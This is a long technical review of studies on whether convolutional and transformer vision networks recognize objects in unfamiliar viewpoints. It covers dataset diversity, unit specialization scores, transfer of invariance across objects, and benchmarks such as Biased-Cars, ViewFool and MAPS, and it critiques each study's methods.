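Training length can also matter. In a later study, *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained for up to 1,000 passes through its data, and accuracy under unfamiliar conditions kept rising after accuracy under familiar ones had levelled off. Stopping training too early could therefore understate how well a network handles new views. Madan and colleagues chose 200 passes for Biased-Cars so that accuracy on the held-out combinations had time to settle.

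They found the same effect of diversity in three other datasets. iLab contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and the other two are versions of MNIST that show handwritten digits at different positions or sizes.

| Dataset | Categories | Poses | Combinations | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-Cars | 5 car models | 5 azimuth bins | 25 | 3,400 |
| iLab | 6 kinds of vehicle | 6 azimuths | 36 | 70,000 |
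| MNIST-Position | 9 digits | 9 positions | 81 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | 9 digits | 9 sizes | 81 | 54,000 |

The digits involve no rotation in depth, so iLab is the main check on the result for viewpoint. UIUC 3D, another set of photographs, showed the same trend, but accuracy was low throughout with only 1,700 training images.

### One network or two

When one network learns two related tasks, learning each can improve its performance on the other. Madan and colleagues tested whether this also helps with unfamiliar combinations of car and view. In their shared design, one network identifies both the car and the view, using the same convolutional layers but separate output layers. In the separate design, one network identifies the car and another identifies the view.

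Both designs did well on familiar combinations, but the separate networks were far more accurate on the held-out ones. The same was true with four other convolutional architectures (ResNeXt, WideResNet, Inception v3 and DenseNet) and in all four main datasets. The researchers also built versions of ResNet-18 that split into two branches after the first, second or third of its four blocks of convolutional layers. Accuracy fell gradually as the tasks shared more blocks.

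Two separate networks have twice as many units as one shared network, but this doesn't explain their advantage, since doubling the number of units in every layer of the shared network hardly changed its accuracy. The separate networks still did much better when the researchers cut their width to a quarter and made the shared network four times as wide, which left the separate networks with an eighth as many units in total. The order of training didn't explain the difference either, since shared networks that learned one task before the other also did worse.

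Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network must preserve information about both the car and the view, which makes it harder for its units to become invariant to either. To test this, they scored the individual units.

### Selectivity, invariance and specialization

For each unit, Madan and colleagues average the activation over all the images of a combination. This gives a grid with *N* categories as rows and *N* views as columns, where *aᵢⱼ* is the average for category *i* and view *j*. The unit's preferred category, *i*\*, is the row with the largest sum. If *â* is the average activation in that row and *ā* is the average in all the other rows, the selectivity for category is

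*S*(category) = (*â* − *ā*) / (*â* + *ā*).

The invariance to view is 1 minus the range of activations in the preferred row:

*I*(view) = 1 − (max*ⱼ* *aᵢ*\**ⱼ* − min*ⱼ* *aᵢ*\**ⱼ*).

Exchanging rows and columns gives the selectivity for view and the invariance to category. A unit counts as a category unit if its selectivity for category is greater than its selectivity for view, and otherwise as a view unit. The specialization score is the geometric mean of the two properties that a unit of that type needs:

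*Γ* = √(*S*(category) × *I*(view)) for a category unit,

*Γ* = √(*S*(view) × *I*(category)) for a view unit.

Suppose that a unit has these average activations for three cars from three views (the numbers are invented):

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Car B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Car C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The unit prefers car A. Its average activation is 0.8 for that car and 0.15 for the other two, so its selectivity for category is 0.65 / 0.95 = 0.68. Its activation for car A ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, so its invariance to view is 0.80. It prefers view 1, but its average activation is 0.40 for that view and 0.35 for the others, so its selectivity for view is only 0.07. The unit is therefore a category unit, with a specialization of √(0.68 × 0.80) = 0.74.

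Madan and colleagues first rescale each grid so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For this unit, that means dividing every entry by 0.9, which leaves the selectivity at 0.68 but lowers the invariance to 0.78 and the specialization to 0.73.

The rescaling can have a much larger effect. If a unit responds with 0.52 to one car and 0.50 to every other car, from every view, its selectivity is 0.02 before rescaling. Rescaling changes the activations to 1 and 0, and all three scores are then 1. The unit might still be useful, because a later layer could amplify such a small preference. But a high score doesn't show that the unit responds much more strongly to one car than to the others.

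The averaging also hides variation. A unit that responds strongly to red Thunderbirds and not at all to black ones can have the same average in every bin, and it will then look invariant. The score measures whether the average response is invariant to view, not whether the response to a given car in a given scene is.

### How the firing score differs

The firing score of Goodfellow and colleagues, described earlier, depends on each unit's threshold. If the threshold for the example unit were 0.6, the unit would fire for car A from all three views. At 0.75, it would not fire for the third view. The range-based score is 0.80 in both cases because it uses the size of the activations and no threshold.

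The two measures also summarize a layer differently. To compare networks of different depths, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the top-scoring 20% of units, because a useful network may use different groups of units for different properties. Madan and colleagues took the median over all category units, and separately over all view units. If a fifth of the units were perfectly invariant and the rest were not, the average would be high and the median low.

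Goodfellow and colleagues used their score to test whether invariance grows with depth. One of their networks had two layers with convolution and pooling, and learned without labels from still photographs of outdoor scenes. They tested its units on striped patterns and video clips.

| Transformation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, striped patterns | 68.7 | 95.3 | 38% |
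| Orientation, striped patterns | 52.3 | 77.8 | 49% |
| Position, video | 15.2 | 23.0 | 51% |
| Rotation in depth, video | 10.7 | 19.3 | 80% |

Invariance to rotation in depth increased most in relative terms but remained the lowest of the four. Units fired on 1% of random inputs, so a score of 19.3 means that a unit still fired about 19% of the time near its preferred input. The rotations were also small, because the transformed inputs came from at most five frames before or after the preferred one. At 60 frames per second, each test covered about a sixth of a second.

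Units in the second layer receive input from 31 × 31 pixels, compared with 11 × 11 in the first, which may account for part of the increase. The effect was smaller in networks without convolution or pooling, which were stacks of up to three autoencoders (layers that learn to reproduce their own input). Deeper layers in these networks were more invariant to rotation, both in the plane and in depth, but slightly less invariant to position. The overall gain was statistically clear, but modest compared with the gain possible from adjusting the training of a single layer. Adding layers alone is evidently not enough to produce much invariance.

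### Specialization and accuracy rise together

In the last convolutional layer of the networks trained on Biased-Cars, the median specialization of both category units and view units rose with the number of training combinations. It was also higher in separate networks than in shared ones, and higher in networks that divided earlier. Accuracy on the held-out combinations followed the same pattern. The differences in invariance were much larger than those in selectivity, so greater diversity mainly made the units respond more evenly to their preferred car or view.

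Shared networks contained both category units and view units. In the separate networks, every unit in the network for cars was a category unit, and every unit in the network for views was a view unit. These labels are a weak measure of how specialized the units are, because a unit gets its label even if it is only slightly more selective for one property than for the other.

Specialization also increased from layer to layer, more strongly in the separate networks. Madan and colleagues report this for the most diverse training sets, with 20 combinations for Biased-Cars and 30 for iLab, so it is unclear whether specialization would increase as much in a network trained on few combinations. There is also no untrained network for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the increase is due to training.

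### Whether specialized units cause the accuracy

Two changes, adding training combinations and separating the tasks, raised both specialization and accuracy. This is better evidence that specialization improves accuracy than a correlation across unrelated networks would be. But both changes affect the whole network, so accuracy may have improved for some other reason. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not remove specialized units or alter their activations to see whether accuracy would fall.

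Part of the correlation may also come from how the score is calculated. The grid covers all the combinations, including exactly one held-out view in every row. Suppose a unit responds to the Thunderbird with 1 in the four familiar bins and 0.3 in the held-out bin, and to the other cars with 0. Its invariance is 0.3, although it would be 1 if the grid contained only the familiar bins. The low score reflects the same failure that the researchers want to explain. Calculating the scores from familiar combinations alone would be a fairer test of whether invariance predicts accuracy on new ones.

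A direct test would be to silence the most specialized units in a trained network and compare the effect with silencing an equal number of other units. If specialization makes generalization possible, silencing the specialized units should reduce accuracy more on held-out combinations than on familiar ones.

Madan and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they removed the pooling step at the end of ResNet-18's convolutional layers. Accuracy in naming digits at held-out positions dropped to the baseline, which is good evidence that the network needs pooling to generalize across positions. This experiment has no equivalent for viewpoint, because averaging over positions does not cancel the effect of rotation in depth.

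According to MIT News, the researchers hoped to find out later whether they could force a network to develop specialized units. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* proposes an "invariance loss" as one of its changes to training. This loss comes closer to manipulating invariance itself, but it would still alter the whole network's weights, so an improvement in accuracy would not show which units were responsible.

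Networks may also generalize without specialized units. The three view-tuned chair units described earlier add up to an invariant response, although each has an invariance score of 0. Li and colleagues' simulations of IT neurons support the same conclusion for position. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their account omits such possibilities.

### Two extreme views decide the invariance score

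The invariance score uses only the highest and lowest activations in the preferred row. Suppose one unit's activation for its preferred car is 1 in four bins and 0 in the fifth, while another's is 1 in one bin and 0 in the other four. Both units score 0, although the first would help recognize the car from most angles. The full tuning curves would show the difference.

The expected range also grows with the number of views. A truly invariant unit whose averages vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05 will score about 0.88 on average with five views and 0.85 with nine. The scores for Biased-Cars and the MNIST datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

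When the views cover only a quarter turn, the score also depends on where a unit's response peaks. For example, a unit might have a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of 29°, as wide as those Logothetis and colleagues measured in monkeys, and not respond to other cars. If its peak is in the middle of the range, its activation in the outermost bins is about 46% of its maximum, measured at the centres of the bins, so its invariance is 0.46. If its peak is in the first bin, its invariance is about 0.05. A unit could also get a perfect score by responding equally to all views from the front to the side of a car, even if it didn't respond at all to views from behind.

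### How far the held-out views are from familiar ones

In the most diverse training set, each car appears in four of the five bins. For three of the cars, the held-out bin lies between two familiar ones, so every held-out view is within 9° of a familiar bin. For the other two, the held-out bin is at the end of the range, and held-out views are up to 18° away. A unit with the monkeys' average tuning width still responds at 95% of its maximum 9° from its peak and at 82% 18° away. Ordinary view-tuned units could therefore respond strongly to the held-out views, so high accuracy with 20 combinations doesn't require units that are invariant over the full 90°.

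This can't fully explain the effect of diversity. In the control that began with the closest views, accuracy rose even though the added views were further away. The added views may have helped the network separate the features of the car from those of the view, which would also weaken the shortcut from view to car.

Madan and colleagues also tested the trained networks outside the original grid. The networks had to name the five cars in views ranging from the side to the back, and to name the azimuth bin of four new car models. In both tests, accuracy again rose with the diversity of the training set, and separate networks again did better. The views from behind are a harder test than a missing 18° bin, but they are still somewhat familiar because the front and back of a car have similar outlines.

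All the objects in Biased-Cars are cars, and Madan and colleagues note that they studied only rigid objects. An animal can change its posture as well as its orientation, so its image can vary greatly even from a fixed viewpoint. The training sets also include the same number of views of every car, so the experiment doesn't test whether invariance learned on some cars carries over to a car the network has seen from only a few angles.

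## Whether invariance learned on some objects carries over to others

In the Biased-Cars experiment, the training images showed every car from the same number of views, but in everyday life people see some objects from more views than others. Someone who has seen many airplanes from all sides may recognize a new one from below after seeing it only from the front. A network could do the same if it learns invariance for features that many objects share, rather than for particular objects.

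### Fifty airplanes, some of them seen from every angle

Cooper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell 50 rendered airplanes apart, using 4,000 pictures of each. Between 10 and 40 of the airplanes were fully seen, meaning their training pictures covered every orientation. The rest were partly seen, meaning their training pictures covered only a small range of orientations, called the seed, such as those with the nose pointing down. The test pictures showed the partly seen airplanes in orientations outside the seed, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

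The researchers repeated the experiment with cars and with Shepard–Metzler objects, the angular strings of cubes known from experiments on mental rotation.

Cooper and colleagues described each orientation by three angles, divided the space of all orientations into small cells, and measured accuracy in each cell. They did this because which orientations the network could handle could not be seen from an average accuracy.

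Accuracy outside the seed rose with the number of fully seen objects, although the total number of pictures stayed the same. But the gain was confined to three kinds of orientation:

- small turns away from the seed;
- rotations of a seed view in the image plane;
- orientations in which the object has nearly the same silhouette as in the seed, including some mirror images.

Accuracy was always well above chance in these orientations, which the researchers call generalizable. It was at or below chance in all others, even with 40 fully seen objects.

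With few fully seen objects, the network mainly handled small turns. With more such objects, it also improved on rotations in the image plane. A simple formula based on the three kinds of orientation correlated with the measured accuracies at more than 0.8 in every condition tested with 40 fully seen objects. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to these same accuracies, so it summarizes the pattern well but does not independently predict it.

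The pattern was much the same with three other convolutional networks and with half as many pictures. It also appeared when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the partly seen ones were strings of cubes, or the reverse. An airplane and a string of cubes have few parts in common, so what carries over must include fairly simple features.

### Units that serve both groups of objects

To find out how the network transfers its experience, Cooper and colleagues recorded from the 512 units in its second-to-last layer. They gave each unit an invariance score between 0 and 1. The score is high if the unit responds to an object in both the seed orientations and a set of other orientations, and low if it responds in only one of these sets.

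The scores for partly seen objects were higher in generalizable orientations than in other orientations, and networks with higher scores were more accurate. The scores for fully and partly seen objects were usually within about 0.1 of each other. A later version of the study added a vision transformer, which had higher scores overall but followed the same trend.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that the two groups share units. Suppose a unit learns from the fully seen airplanes to detect a T-shaped tail at any angle in the picture. If a partly seen airplane has such a tail, the unit also responds to it in the seed, and the classifier learns to connect the unit with that airplane's label. When the picture is rotated, the unit still responds, so the classifier can still use it to label the airplane, even though the network was never trained on this airplane at the new angle.

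The same reasoning seems to predict transfer for rotation in depth, since the fully seen airplanes appeared in those orientations too. The unit scores suggest why this transfer failed. Even for fully seen objects, the scores were low outside the generalizable orientations, although the network recognized these objects almost perfectly there. It probably used different units for different views, much as the summed response of several view-tuned units can be invariant. Training on every view made the network's answers invariant but not its individual units, so little invariance could transfer to other objects.

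As with Biased-Cars, this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not silence the shared units.

It is also unclear how well any observer could have done, because the seed hides some surfaces. In the later version, Cooper and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's learning, since the network can distinguish all the objects in every orientation it has trained on. This shows that the airplanes look different from one another in each orientation, but not that the seed contains enough information to match an unfamiliar view to the right airplane. In an earlier version, they acknowledged that the task might be impossible even for people. A test with human observers would help settle the question.

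### Entirely new classes

The partly seen airplanes still belonged to the training set. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* describes a test with classes absent from training. Valerio Biscione and Jeffrey Bowers asked whether networks can acquire "online" invariance, the ability to recognize a new object in other poses after seeing it once.

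They trained seven convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-201, on ten classes of ShapeNet objects, including benches, bottles and buses. They trained each network with one kind of change to the pictures: position, size, rotation in the image plane, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They trained other networks on unchanged pictures. For viewpoint, they rendered each object from 90 directions, combining ten azimuths 36° apart with nine camera heights.

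Testing a new class with a classifier would normally require further training, which could erase the invariance the network had learned. Biscione and Bowers avoided this by comparing activations directly. They measured the cosine similarity between a layer's activations for two pictures, which is 1 if the two lists of activations are proportional to each other. Let *I* be the average similarity between two poses of the same object, and *U* the average similarity between different objects. To correct for layers that represent all objects alike, as the untrained VGG11 did, they compute an adjusted invariance,

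(*I* − *U*) / (1 − *U*).

If *I* is 0.95, the result is only 0.5 when *U* is 0.90, but 0.875 when *U* is 0.60. The adjustment matters most for networks trained on unchanged pictures. These networks gave very similar activations for a car turned by 90° and a horse turned by 5°.

If the network had trained on a transformation, its adjusted invariance for new classes was high over most of that transformation's range. Otherwise, adjusted invariance fell sharply after even small changes.

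The researchers also used the similarities to pick out a target object from five candidates, one of which was the same object in another random pose. They counted the choice as correct if that candidate's activations were the most similar to the target's. Accuracy was about 90% for every transformation except viewpoint, for which it was about 70%. Guessing would give 20%. With the ETH-80 photographs, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60%.

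An eighth network learned without class labels by judging whether two pictures showed the same object. The table shows its accuracy on pairs of pictures from new classes, where guessing would give 50%.

| Transformation | New ShapeNet classes | ETH-80 photographs | New ShapeNet classes, after training on unchanged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 83% | 67% | 51% |
| Position | 95% | 93% | 51% |
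| Size | 95% | 93% | 51% |
| Rotation in the image plane | 97% | 93% | 51% |

Viewpoint transfers worst in every test, and the gap is widest when the new objects are photographs.

Training on five objects per class, or 50 in total, gave the seven classifiers about as much invariance on new classes as training on 500 per class. Adding more objects without varying their pose did not help, so the variety of poses mattered more than the number of pictures. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for changes to flat pictures, finding that having the right invariances affected performance on a new task much more than the number of training samples, the architecture or the relationship between the old and new classes did.

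However, training on one kind of change did not carry over to others, except between brightness and contrast. For example, training on changes in position did not help with changes in size or viewpoint.

### When pose becomes a clue to the label

Two other studies found much weaker transfer. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (*Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, 2020) used the design that Cooper and colleagues later adapted, but with flat photographs. They trained a modified AlexNet to identify 388 people, with a transformation such as blurring or a quarter turn applied to the pictures of only some people. They tested the network on transformed pictures of the others.

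Accuracy on these people rose as more people had transformed pictures in the training set. The rise was considerable for blurring but only a few percentage points for rotations of 90° or 180°. This seems to contradict both Cooper and colleagues and Biscione and Bowers, who found that rotation in the image plane transfers well.

The range of angles may explain part of the difference. In the two studies with rendered objects, training covered rotations of every size, so units could learn from a gradual series of changes. The faces went directly from upright to a quarter or half turn. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) gives theoretical support for the importance of spacing. It models a very wide network as classifying pictures by their similarity to training pictures. In this model, a network can correctly classify unseen transformations of a class only if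 the classes are distinct enough and the transformed versions of each class are close enough together. The theory reproduces the failures of three types of network on partly rotated digits.

According to the analysis, ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. Cooper and colleagues' results for rotations in the image plane are hard to reconcile with such a broad claim, because the partly seen airplanes had no nearby training views for many of these angles.

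The choice of labels is probably another reason for weak transfer. If only some people's pictures are rotated in training, rotation becomes a clue to identity. Zaidi and colleagues found evidence that the network used this clue. When it had seen only a few people transformed, it identified transformed pictures of them almost perfectly but usually mistook transformed pictures of anyone else for one of them. The same shortcut could explain why accuracy in Cooper and colleagues' experiment sometimes fell below chance, since every training picture in an orientation outside the seed showed a fully seen airplane.

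Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, found what looks like the same problem with rendered objects from 54 classes. They further trained eleven networks, already trained on large image collections, while varying one factor for half of the objects in half of the classes. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when new objects departed from their usual pose, size, position or lighting.

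| Factor | No variation in further training | Variation in half of the classes, tested on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| Size | 20.2 | 47.9 |
| Position | 6.4 | 45.9 |
| Colour of the light | 3.2 | 49.7 |

The comparison is approximate because the published caption describes the second set of figures as differences between the two groups of classes. But the effect of position is large. These networks could already handle shifted objects, and training them on shifted examples of some classes made them much worse at recognizing the others. If invariance had simply failed to transfer, their accuracy would not have changed. The networks more likely learned to associate unusual positions with the classes that varied.

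This shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The loss also rose, from about 5 points to nearly 40, when Ibrahim and colleagues varied the position of 5% of the objects without restricting the variation to particular classes. They attribute the increase to overfitting, and it disappeared once enough objects varied.

They also found that classes very similar to the varying ones lost less accuracy. But they judged similarity by the meanings of the class names, so the result doesn't show how similar the shapes have to be. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, report weak transfer in another common situation, where some classes have far fewer examples than others. Their networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even when training compensated for the imbalance.

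Biscione and Bowers' design avoids the shortcut because every training class varied and the test used no labels. Their test was also easier in other ways. They drew the candidates at random from ten classes, so if each class was equally likely, none of the four wrong candidates shared the target's class in about two thirds of the trials. In those trials, a network could choose correctly by matching a sofa with a sofa, whereas Cooper and colleagues' network had to distinguish one airplane from 49 others. About 30% of random pairs of views would also have azimuths no more than 36° apart, and the objects were always upright.

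The test views therefore explain some of the disagreement about rotation in depth, but the labels and the wrong alternatives matter at least as much. One experiment could separate these influences by running the five-candidate test on the networks Cooper and colleagues trained, with candidates from one class and views a fixed angle apart.

### Changing the training to produce invariant units

If invariant units help a network apply what it learned on one object to another, training that makes units more invariant should improve recognition of unfamiliar combinations of object and condition. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*. They trained ResNet-18 on some combinations and tested it on the rest, as in the Biased-Cars experiment. Their four datasets were shifted digits, photographs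 of toy vehicles from different angles, rendered cars from different angles, and photographs of household goods under different lighting.

They tried three changes separately:

- *Late stopping* extends training from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data.
- *Tuned batch normalization* alters how the network rescales its activations. It does so using a running average of past activations, and a setting called momentum determines how slowly this average changes. The usual value, 0.99, was too high in almost all cases.
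- *The invariance loss* penalizes the distance between the activations of 512 late units for two pictures of the same object or category.

The invariance loss is the most relevant to transfer. If the training set has no picture of a certain car from behind, no pair of pictures includes that view. The loss can make the network's responses to the car's training views more alike, but any invariance to the missing view has to come from training on other cars pictured from behind.

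Sakai and colleagues used Madan and colleagues' formulas for selectivity and invariance, but summarized each layer by the highest-scoring fifth of its units. They had three levels of training diversity in each dataset, which gave 12 comparisons for each change.

| Change to training | Accuracy on new combinations rose | Unit score rose | Accuracy rose when the score rose | Accuracy rose when the score did not |
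|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late stopping | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned batch normalization | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

Accuracy and unit scores usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.89 across all the networks. But this figure combines different datasets and levels of diversity, and Madan and colleagues had already found that diversity raises both.

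The counts in the table are a more direct but weaker test. Accuracy rose in 88% of the cases where the score rose and in 60% of those where it did not. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the 36 cases were independent (Fisher's exact test). The table records whether each rose, not which rose first, so it does not show that increases in the score "precede" the gains in accuracy, as Sakai and colleagues write. They acknowledge that when accuracy rises without the score, another mechanism may be responsible, or the score may miss some kinds of invariance.

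The way the researchers chose settings may also have favoured the three changes. For each method, they used the settings that gave the highest accuracy on unfamiliar combinations in a separate trial. They chose from five settings for the ordinary network and up to 100 for the invariance loss.

Late stopping gave the largest gain, 22 percentage points. Using all three changes at once led to lower accuracy than ordinary training in 7 of 12 cases.

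## Pretrained models tested on objects in many rendered poses

Most networks in practical use learned from large photo collections in which nobody controlled the objects' poses. Researchers can test these pretrained networks by rendering familiar objects in unfamiliar poses. These tests usually measure only the network's final output, so they give little direct information about units. However, they cover far more models and kinds of object than the experiments described so far.

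### Right in three per cent of poses

In an early test of this kind, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed renders of 30 vehicles and street objects to Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object. When the objects were rendered at random orientations, positions and distances, it was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object.

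The choice of poses explains part of this result. The object's distance from the camera varied over a range of 28 units, while the ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. Only the object's centre had to be inside the picture. Many objects must therefore have looked very small, and some were probably cut off at the edge. In most of the poses that the network recognized, the object was close to the camera.

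Alcorn and colleagues took poses that the network had classified correctly and replaced one value at a time with a random one. A new pitch angle typically caused an error in 83% of cases, a new roll angle in 81%, a new yaw angle in 69%, and a new horizontal position in 42%. A new distance, which changes the object's apparent size, caused an error in 81%, about as often as a new pitch or roll angle.

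AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified. But it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so we can infer little from the overlap about whether the two networks fail for the same reasons.

Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet further on the difficult poses. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. As in the experiment with the 50 airplanes, training on many views of some objects helped only a little with others.

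### What larger training sets improved

Four years later, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 newer networks on 17 objects, each turned around one axis at a time and kept at a constant size. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points from its level on views within 10° of upright, depending on the network.

Even the largest of these drops is much milder than the 2018 result, partly because the networks are better and partly because random poses like those of Alcorn and colleagues combine more changes. Abbas and Deny also tested combinations, though of fewer changes. Turning the objects around all three axes lowered accuracy by up to another 16.5 points, and varying their size as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy on the combination was close to the product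 of the accuracies for rotation and size alone. For example, a network that is right 70% of the time for rotated objects and 80% for resized ones would be right about 56% of the time when both change.

Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, did worst, and those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k did better. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. But a smaller network trained in the same way on the same images was no better than many networks trained on ImageNet-21k. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did no better than Noisy Student, possibly because Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of the images, while SWAG's included only cropping and flipping.

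Those rotated copies helped most with rotation of the whole picture. The Noisy Student networks handled that kind of rotation very well and rotation in depth less well. Every network did worst when an object had turned 90° in depth.

### People and vision-language models

Some poses may be hard for any observer. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people and models the same 147 pictures of 51 objects. They chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would be right half the time. The models included five image classifiers and several vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input.

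| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures from those that Noisy Student misclassified, and used its wrong answers as the second label. On the other rotated pictures, the five classifiers averaged 80%, still well below the human score.

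People needed time to do well on rotated objects. When a flickering pattern replaced the picture after 40 milliseconds, their accuracy was close to that of the classifiers. The pattern may interrupt feedback between visual areas. The classifiers have no such feedback because they process each picture in a single forward pass. But people who saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds made different mistakes from the classifiers, so the classifiers don't fully model human vision even at that short viewing time.

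Gemini nearly matched people who had no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models might use the two labels to reinterpret the picture, or might have been trained on different data. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also dates from 2024, and all three companies have since released newer models.

### Searching for the worst views

A model can have high average accuracy across viewpoints and still always fail within a small range of them. ViewFool (2022) searches for such views. According to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), ViewFool first builds a 3D representation of an object from pictures taken from several sides. It then adjusts a probability distribution over viewpoints so that views drawn from it mislead the model. Another term in the objective keeps the distribution from shrinking to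 a single view.

The same paper criticizes ViewFool for not finding diverse views. If a model failed on a chair both from below and from behind, for example, the search might find only one of these regions. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, replace ViewFool's distribution with a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, which can cover separate regions. They also train the classifier on the views the search finds, so it learns to reduce its error where it is highest. They report that this makes various classifiers significantly more robust to viewpoint.

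### MAPS and its nine factors

Seventeen or 30 objects are too few to show which failures are typical. PUG:ImageNet, a dataset from 2023, has 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and varies their background, size, texture, orientation and lighting, but it consists of finished pictures. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, assembled 2,618 objects from 560 ImageNet classes, together with software that renders them on demand. (3DIEBench has more objects, but its classes don't match the labels of ImageNet models.)

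The software controls nine factors:

- the camera's azimuth, elevation, distance and roll, which rotates the picture in its plane;
- the light's azimuth, elevation and power;
- the background's hue and saturation.

Galella and colleagues first searched for settings in which AlexNet, ResNet-50 or a vision transformer recognized each object. They found such settings for every object except five elongated ones, such as a bullet train. They found settings for those five after moving the camera closer than its normal minimum distance.

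They then tested 20 models on 100 of the classes, with 5,000 pictures of each object. They chose the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once. This covers all nine ranges evenly, whereas a grid with only five values per factor would need almost two million pictures per object.

For each picture, they calculated the decision margin,

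*y* = *z*(correct class) − max *z*(any other class),

where *z* is the score that the model gives to a class before converting the scores to probabilities. If a strawberry gets 8 for "strawberry" and at most 6 for any other class, the margin is 2. A positive margin means a correct answer. If a change in lighting lowers every score by 3, the margin stays the same, as it should, because the answer does too.

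### Linear and quadratic effects

For every pair of model and object, Galella and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the nine factors. They rescaled the margin and the factors to a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of −0.4 for distance would mean that the margin falls by 0.4 standard deviations when distance rises by one. Because the sampling makes the factors nearly independent, each coefficient is also close to the factor's correlation with the margin.

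Distance had the largest effect on average, and the margin fell as the camera moved away. Roll, background saturation and elevation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting factors mattered less.

However, a straight line can miss important effects. Suppose a model's margin for a chair is 2 from the side but −1 from directly above and below. Elevation determines whether the model is right, but the best straight line through these three points is flat. The researchers therefore fitted a second regression that also included the square of each factor and the product of each pair. In this regression, elevation had a strong quadratic effect, and the margin fell steeply towards the extreme low and high views.

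The linear regression has a similar problem with azimuth. A car might be easy to recognize from either side but hard from the front and back, so its margin rises and falls twice per turn. The linear regression represents azimuth by its sine and cosine, which rise and fall only once, so it would give azimuth a coefficient of zero. The second regression can capture the pattern. A small linear coefficient for azimuth is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

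### How the models cluster

Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors in all 20 models, but sensitivity to other factors varied. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and similar accuracy on the rendered pictures, yet differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and the power of the light.

Galella and colleagues compared the models by measuring the distance between their tables of coefficients, which have one row per object and one column per factor. AlexNet was far from all the other models. ConvNeXt, a recent family of convolutional networks, was closer to the transformers than to older convolutional networks. They conclude that detailed design choices matter more than whether a network is convolutional or a transformer.

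This is plausible, since ConvNeXt's designers borrowed several features from transformers. But all eight ConvNeXt and transformer models are also more accurate, scoring at least 79.7% on ImageNet, while the other 12 score at most 77.7%. The clusters could therefore reflect how well the models recognize objects, or differences in how their developers trained them.

### Limits of the coefficients

All 20 models were trained on ImageNet-1k. This makes the comparison between architectures fairer, but it can't show the effects of training data, which mattered most in Abbas and Deny's tests. Galella and colleagues attribute the models' shared weakness on distant and extreme views to a lack of such views in ImageNet, but testing this would require models trained on other images. A simpler possible explanation for the weakness on distant views is that a small object covers few pixels, which would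 make it harder for any model to recognize.

The size of a coefficient also depends on the range the experimenter samples. Suppose that a model's margin falls by 1 for each unit of distance and rises by 1 for each unit of some other factor. If both factors vary over 7 units, their coefficients are −0.71 and 0.71. If only the range of distances shrinks to 1 unit, the coefficients become −0.14 and 0.99, although the model hasn't changed.

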